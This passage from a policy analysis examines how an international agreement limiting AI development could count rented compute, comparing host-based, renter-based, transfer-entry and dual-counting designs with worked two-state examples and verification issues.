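The OPCW's form also lets a state reply that it has checked its figures and found no error, but rivals limiting each other's AI development would need to resolve the discrepancy. If neither state corrected its figure within, say, 60 days, inspectors would examine the provider's allocation logs and the customer's invoices. Making these inspections routine would be better than waiting for one state to accuse another. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200 routine inspections of industrial facilities, but no member requested a challenge inspection, which a state can demand when it suspects a violation (OPCW, 2025).

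### Explaining a gap of 60,000 chips

Suppose H declares that its providers rented 300,000 H100e to companies from R for a whole quarter, and R declares 240,000. The asymmetry is the difference, 60,000, divided by the average, 270,000, or 22%. Three kinds of explanation would fit these totals.

The gap could come from a reseller. A cloud company from R might rent all 300,000 chips and sublet 60,000 of them to customers in a third state, S. H's providers would know only the cloud company, so H would list all the chips under R, while R would correctly subtract the 60,000 that its company sublet.

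The gap could also come from how each state converts units. The contracts might cover 120,000 B200 chips, which H converts at 2.5 H100e each and R at 2.0. Or R's companies might have had 180,000 H100e all quarter and another 120,000 from the middle of it. H would then get 300,000 by counting on the last day, and R would get 240,000 by averaging over the quarter.

Alternatively, one of the two states may be lying. R may be hiding 60,000 chips that one of its companies uses for a secret project, or H's army may be using the chips while H lists them under R to reduce its own total. Either lie would lower the liar's renter-based total and make H's figure larger than R's.

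| Explanation | What the contract lists show | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | R accepts all the contracts but reports 60,000 as sublet | The resale contracts; S declares the same 60,000 |
| Different conversion rates | The physical chips agree, but each of R's H100e figures is 20% lower | Recalculation with the shared table |
| Count on one day against an average | The gap is entirely in contracts that began during the quarter | Start dates in the provider's logs |
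| R hides rentals | H lists contracts that R does not, and the rest match | Payments from R's company; logs showing its use |
| H invents rentals | H lists contracts that R does not, and the rest match | No payments; logs showing other users |

Contract lists cannot distinguish the last two cases, but payment records might. If the disputed chips are 24,000 B200s rented for $14,000 each per year, the price per chip that Tencent reportedly agreed to pay Oracle, the customer would owe about $84 million a quarter. Payments of that size would be hard to hide from an inspector who can see the provider's accounts. They might come from a subsidiary in another state, so the inspector would also have to find out who owns the payer.

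A real gap could have several causes at once. The published conversion rates for the B200 are 2.3 and 2.5, not 2.0 and 2.5. If R used 2.3, its 240,000 H100e would equal about 104,000 B200s, compared with 120,000 in H's records. About 16,000 chips would still be unexplained after correcting the units.

The agreement also has to say which state counts the 60,000 chips during the dispute. It could let a host subtract only the rentals that the renting state has confirmed. H would then count the disputed chips in its own total, which would give it a reason to make providers collect better evidence from their customers. But R could refuse to confirm genuine rentals to use up H's cap.

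### What hosts and renters must disclose today

Host disclosure is still far from what this procedure would need, as Malaysia's plans show. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani announced the planned disclosure of chip imports and power use on 12 November 2026. He said the government needed to know where data centres were and which operators and large cloud companies were behind them. Of 117 approved projects, 55 had begun operating.

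The requirement is not yet law. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the Digital Ministry expects to present its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. Johari's ministry intends to collect information about customers "on an ongoing basis" under the new requirements. That information could eventually let Malaysia attribute its chips to the states that rent them, but none of the announcements mentions hours of use.

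Imports are also a poor guide to how many chips are in the country. Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required 30 days' notice before anyone exports advanced American AI chips, but the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, interprets this as covering only chips that might be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. If that interpretation is right, a register based on imports could include many chips that have legally left.

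Electricity data would reveal only gross inconsistencies. Tom's Hardware, quoted by The Vanguard USA, considers it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips in a building from power use alone. Malaysia already makes data centres declare their annual demand and use 85% of their declared maximum, according to w.media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent 'phantom' power demand by data centers* (2026). The rules are meant to stop companies from booking electricity they don't need, but they might also encourage operators to keep their consumption up, which would make the figures a less reliable sign of how heavily the chips are used. The think tank ISIS Malaysia argues that neither operators nor governments know what goes on inside a data centre, and recommends rules for disclosing and verifying workloads.

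No state seems to require its companies to declare the chips they rent abroad. The American remote access rule places duties on chip suppliers and data centres but gives the renting state's government no information. Trade surveys come closest to a renter's declaration. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis collects figures on cloud computing and data storage as a single item, which grew from 1% of American imports of computer services in 2006 to 22% in 2024. The figures are in dollars and do not separate AI chip rental from email storage.

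The working group's draft includes a sample questionnaire for companies that use cloud services. It asks how much each company spends on foreign providers, where those providers are, and whether the company knows which data centres it uses. A state could turn this into a renter's declaration by adding the contract number, the type of chip and the hours reserved.

### What a comparison cannot catch

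Mirror data exist only for cross-border rentals. A state's use of its own chips, shown on the diagonal of the host-renter matrix, has no second record. The comparison also misses rentals that neither state declares. A provider in H would hide smuggled chips from its own government, and if its customer in R also did not report the rental, both declarations would omit the chips and still match.

The two records also have to be independent, so R's figure has to come from its own companies' accounts. If providers in H sent their customer lists to R, and R copied the figures into its declaration, the asymmetry would always be close to zero, even if every list was wrong.

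Collusion is harder if the agreement also keeps a register of chips. Suppose H and R agree to declare 240,000 rented chips instead of 300,000. H must still account for the other 60,000 on its territory. It could count them as its own use or claim that they are idle, though a power reading could disprove that they are idle. It would be easier for H to declare that it rented them to companies from a state outside the agreement, which files no declaration. A friendly member with room under its cap could help even more by declaring that it rented the chips, so that all three declarations matched.

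Outside estimates are little help in detecting this. Zakaria's range for the foreign compute available to Chinese companies, 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, is far too wide to reveal 60,000 missing chips. Inspectors would have to visit the data centre, find out which company's jobs were running on the chips, and trace who paid for them.

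## Arguments for host-based, renter-based and dual counting

Comparing declarations can show whether a host and a renter agree about a rental, but it doesn't settle whose limit the rental should count against. Nobody seems to have argued that question for an international count of compute, though two existing debates come close. Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements mostly start from data centers, which implies a host-based count, while those who argued in 2026 about Chinese companies' access to cloud services mostly started from the customer, which implies a renter-based one.

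### The case for counting by renter

An agreement to limit AI development is mainly about who ends up with the models. If a Chinese laboratory rents chips in Malaysia to train a model, the laboratory ends up with the model and Malaysia receives rent. Supporters of American cloud restrictions make a similar argument, which Tan summarises as the view that it is inconsistent to restrict chip sales while letting anyone use the same chips remotely. Mike Lawler, the congressman behind the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. Senators from both parties have sponsored a version of the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

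These people want to restrict access to compute, and none of them proposes a count. The argument about consistency still applies to a count, because a cap that covered a company's own chips but not its rented ones would have the same gap. The American government seems to have been divided even on restricting access. WilmerHale takes the announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

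One objection to the restrictions applies less to a renter-based cap. Haishi Li, an economist in Hong Kong interviewed in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak 2026), thinks the November rule leaves the whole Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. A renter-based cap would not favour them in this way, because an H100-equivalent of Chinese chips in Shanghai would use up as much of China's limit as an H100-equivalent of Nvidia chips in Johor.

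Renter-based counting also prevents a state from lowering its total by moving work abroad. In the two-state example, H hosts 1,000,000 chips, of which R's companies rent 300,000, and R hosts another 500,000 for its own companies. Suppose R's companies close a data centre with 100,000 chips at home and rent 100,000 new ones in H. R's host-based total falls from 500,000 to 400,000, but its renter-based total stays at 800,000.

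The closest evidence that companies respond to such a gain is the rise in chip imports by China's neighbours after Washington tightened its export controls. Tan warns that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent in the United States instead, and the November rule restricts only foreign ones. A renter-based count covers chips rented in either place, because it doesn't depend on where the chips are.

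A company that gains nothing by moving its work could still escape its state's cap by moving its headquarters to a state with room under its own cap, or by selling a majority stake to an owner there. This is probably the smaller problem, because moving a company is slower and more expensive than moving a workload. The parties could reduce it further by counting a company toward its old state for, say, two years after a move.

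A third argument, which nobody seems to have made in print, is that host-based counting is unfair to small hosts. A country might have a cap of 50,000 H100e, the figure in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. One foreign customer with 37,500 H100e, about the size of Tencent's reported deal with Datasection, would then leave 12,500 for the country's own companies.

Small hosts might like this result but dislike the customer checks it requires. Tan expects South-east Asian states to object to these checks, which would cost them revenue and extend American authority over infrastructure on their territory. He also reports a fear that data centres there would switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. Ansari describes similar complaints about "AI protectionism" and American dominance. An agreement signed by the host would address the complaint about sovereignty better than a unilateral American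 rule, but it would not make the checks cheaper.

### The case for counting by host

Inspectors can check host-based counts by visiting buildings, but they can't check a rental contract that way. Today's chips are also not secure enough to be checked reliably from a distance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing chips secure enough for remote checks against a determined state would take two to five years. Until then, they argue, nobody can verify what chips are doing without knowing where they are. Their draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every declared site within 12 hours of an international airport. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras.

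Most published proposals emphasise checks at the data centre. In the tables by Koopmanschap and Barten, seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, but only two include customer checks by compute providers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are built into chips or attached to them, so they belong in the data centre. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, which could also work in the renter's country.

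This argument supports collecting evidence where the chips are much more strongly than it supports counting the compute toward the host. An inspector who counts 2,000 chips in Norway can also ask who rents them, and the parties can then assign the chips to any state they like. The main advantage of a host-based total is that it requires only the type, number and location of the chips, while a renter-based total also requires each customer's identity and ownership and the hours it used. Ansari points out that this kind of monitoring collects information about what customers do, and considers the conflict with privacy too fundamental for better engineering to remove.

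The host can also act. Scher and colleagues think a state could shut down data centres without much collateral damage. Lehdonvirta and colleagues say hosting gives some influence to governments that have neither the leading developers, as the United States does, nor a market that developers can't ignore, as the EU does. Such a government could require checks when a customer's code and data arrive at the data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* cautions that a legal claim over a data centre gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim and the company cooperates.

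Norway could disconnect ByteDance whichever state's total included the chips, so the host's power doesn't depend on the count. But a host-based count would give Norway a reason to watch foreign customers if they used up its limit. The host's power matters most if the agreement collapses, because the host could then use the chips and the renter couldn't. A host-based count is therefore the right one for estimating who could break out, but not who is training models now.

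The most practical objection to renter-based counting is that renters can evade it by using front companies, masking their locations and splitting workloads. Tan cites findings by the US Government Accountability Office that BIS is already short of resources for checking hardware exports. None of these tricks changes the number of chips in a building. If a front company in a third state, Q, rented the 300,000 chips for R, R's renter-based total would drop by 300,000 and every host-based total would stay the same. But R's host-based total would be unaffected only because it never included the rented chips.

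States can also evade a host-based count by concealing a whole facility. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had identified sites holding only 15% of the world's leading AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so inspectors with access to sales records should do much better.

### Four designs compared

The parties could use the two kinds of record in at least four ways. No published proposal seems to compare them, and the figures below are worked examples.

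- Single basis: every state counts by host, or every state counts by renter.
- Transfer entry: every state starts from its host-based total. A host deducts a rental only after the renting state has added the same amount to its own total.
- Higher of two: every state works out both totals, and the larger one counts against its cap.
- Dual counting: every state has a stock cap on its host-based total and a use budget on its renter-based total.

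Each cell in the table gives H's total, then R's, in millions of H100e, with use expressed as chips running all year. The renter-based figures assume that each state reports what its own companies use.

| Case | All by host | All by renter | Transfer entry | Higher of two | Dual counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states report the rental | 1.0 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 0.8 | Stock 1.0 / 0.5, use 0.7 / 0.8 |
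| R leaves the rental out | 1.0 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | Stock 1.0 / 0.5, use 0.7 / 0.5 |
| A front company in Q rents the chips for R, and Q declares them | 1.0 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | Stock 1.0 / 0.5, use 0.7 / 0.5 |
| H has another 0.1 million idle chips | 1.1 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 1.1 / 0.8 | Stock 1.1 / 0.5, use 0.7 / 0.8 |
| R's companies rent another 0.2 million new chips in H | 1.2 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 1.2 / 1.0 | Stock 1.2 / 0.5, use 0.7 / 1.0 |
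| R's companies rent another 0.2 million chips in a non-member state | 1.0 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | Stock 1.0 / 0.5, use 0.7 / 1.0 |

A single basis is the simplest design, but it leaves the gaps shown in the table. If everyone counts by host, R's companies can rent any number of chips abroad while R's total stays at 0.5 million. For this, the parties need only a register of chips and inspectors to check it. If everyone counts by renter, the 0.3 million chips go uncounted when R leaves them out, and idle chips count toward nobody. The parties then need to know the identity, ownership and hours of every large customer, including domestic ones.

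#### Transfer entries

A transfer entry puts the risk of a missing record on the host. If R leaves the rental out, H can't deduct it, so the chips stay in H's total and the sum is still 1.5 million. H also counts idle chips. The members' totals therefore add up to the number of chips on their territory plus any chips their companies rent from non-members. The parties can compare the number on their territory with production records.

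Climate policy has a similar device. Article 6 of the Paris Agreement lets one country pay for emission cuts in another and count them toward its own target. To prevent both countries from claiming the same cut, the parties agreed in Glasgow in 2021 on "corresponding adjustments". The country that made the cut adds the transferred amount back to its emissions balance, and the country that uses it subtracts the same amount. For compute, the entries are reversed, so the host subtracts and the renting state adds. In both cases one country gains from its entry and the other loses, so the country that gains should not be able to record its entry alone.

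The parties could adapt for rentals the procedure for moving physical chips in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under that procedure, a state must give 14 days' notice of a transfer and wait for approval. For an international transfer, the sending and receiving states also coordinate with the agreement's technical body on routing, custody and receipt. For a rental, the provider could ask the customer's state for confirmation before the service starts. If R refused to confirm, H's provider could decline the contract. The refusal would then cut off R's own companies instead of adding their genuine rentals to H's total.

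Transfer entries require less data than a full renter-based count, because H has to document only the rentals it wants to deduct. But an entry is accurate only if the confirmation is. In the front-company case, Q confirms the rental in good faith, H deducts it, and R's total is 0.3 million too low. A friendly state with spare room under its cap could also knowingly confirm R's rentals as its own, perhaps for money. When R's companies rent compute in a non-member state, the host isn't a party and deducts nothing, so the parties depend on what those companies report.

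#### The higher of two figures

Scher and colleagues' draft applies this type of rule to a training run's operations, counting them either as 16-bit equivalents or in whatever format the developer used, whichever total is higher. Applied to national totals, the rule prevents a state from choosing the smaller figure, so H can't reduce its total by citing foreign customers, nor can R by citing foreign data centres.

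However, the totals no longer add up to the number of chips. H's 1.0 million and R's 0.8 million make 1.8 million, but only 1.5 million chips exist. The excess of 0.3 million equals the shortfall when every state declares its smaller total.

The excess also leaves room for growth. R could install 0.3 million more chips and rent them to H's companies. R would then host 0.8 million and use 0.8 million, and H would host 1.0 million and use 1.0 million, so neither state's figure would change. The caps would limit the two states to a total of 1.8 million chips instead of 1.5 million. The design also needs complete records of both hosting and use from every state, as dual counting does, but it uses only one of each state's two totals.

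#### Dual counting

Dual counting keeps both totals and never adds them together. Each chip in a member state appears once in the stock total, and the work it does appears once in the use total. In the example, the stock caps would be 1.0 million chips for H and 0.5 million for R. At a reference utilisation of 50%, the use budgets would be about 3.1 billion chip-hours a year for H and 3.5 billion for R. If H's providers wanted to install another 0.2 million chips for R's companies, H would need room under its stock cap and R would need room in its use budget.

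Inspectors can also check the two totals against each other. When R leaves out the rental, the members declare 1.5 million installed chips but only 1.2 million in use. Inspectors would then know to look for the other 0.3 million chips and find out whether they are idle. This check can fail because members' use of chips in non-member states raises the total in use. If R left out 0.2 million chips in H and declared 0.2 million in a non-member state, the two would cancel out.

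The US rule already tests both the customer and the destination, which shows that a government can apply both tests. But it sets no national total by customer or by destination, so it doesn't show that two sets of limits would work.

Dual counting is the most demanding of the four designs because it needs the host's register, the providers' customer records and a burst limit on top of the budget. Reserved clusters are somewhat easier to handle, since the chips can stay in the host's stock while the reservation counts toward the renter's burst limit. Dual counting is again unfair to small hosts, because a foreign customer's chips still use up the host's stock cap. Higher stock caps for these hosts would reduce this problem but also allow them a larger reserve.

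Dual counting seems the best choice for rivals who fear both secret progress and a sudden breakout, if they will accept that much inspection. If they want a single total, the transfer entry is probably better than purely host-based or renter-based counting, since it counts every chip in a member state once even when one party fails to report.

### Compute with no identified renter

Some rentals will have no identifiable renter under any of these designs. A reseller may refuse to name its customer, or the chain of ownership may end at a company whose records nobody can obtain. The agreement needs a default for these cases, and the best one is probably to count the compute toward the host state, for every hour the customer reserved, until another state adds it to its own total.

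No published proposal seems to contain this rule, but several use similar presumptions. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, and AI development that breaks the limits without authorisation counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Baker and colleagues mention that the parties could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate with verification, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The November 2026 rule has a similar presumption about data centres that withhold customer information.

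Compute whose renter is unidentified should count toward the host by default, because the host can order the provider to identify the customer or end the service. Counting it toward a suspected renter would let rivals inflate each other's totals with accusations, and counting it toward no state would reward customers for staying anonymous. If H's providers could not identify the renters of 40,000 of the 300,000 chips, H would declare 0.74 million and R 0.76 million, and the sum would still be 1.5 million.

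The default gives R room for 40,000 more chips when its companies hide their identities. If H is well below its cap, it may not object, and its providers could even sell anonymity. A deadline would limit this. Providers could have 90 days to identify any customer that uses more than a million chip-hours a year, and would then have to suspend any they had not identified. Smaller customers could stay in the host's total permanently. If they made up 5% of the 300,000 rented chips, they would add 15,000 chips to H's total, a modest addition that would avoid the need to check thousands of small accounts.

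The same default works in the use budget under dual counting, where the unidentified hours would count toward H. It fails when the host is outside the agreement, because no member's host-based total includes the chips. The compute could then count toward the provider's home state, which can require records from its own companies. American companies operate 56%, by investment value, of the projects outside the United States that *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* classes as AI-related, so much of this compute might count toward the United States. For another 25%, the researchers could not identify an operator from public sources. If such sites are in non-member states, the agreement's secretariat could only estimate their compute and record it separately from every state's total.
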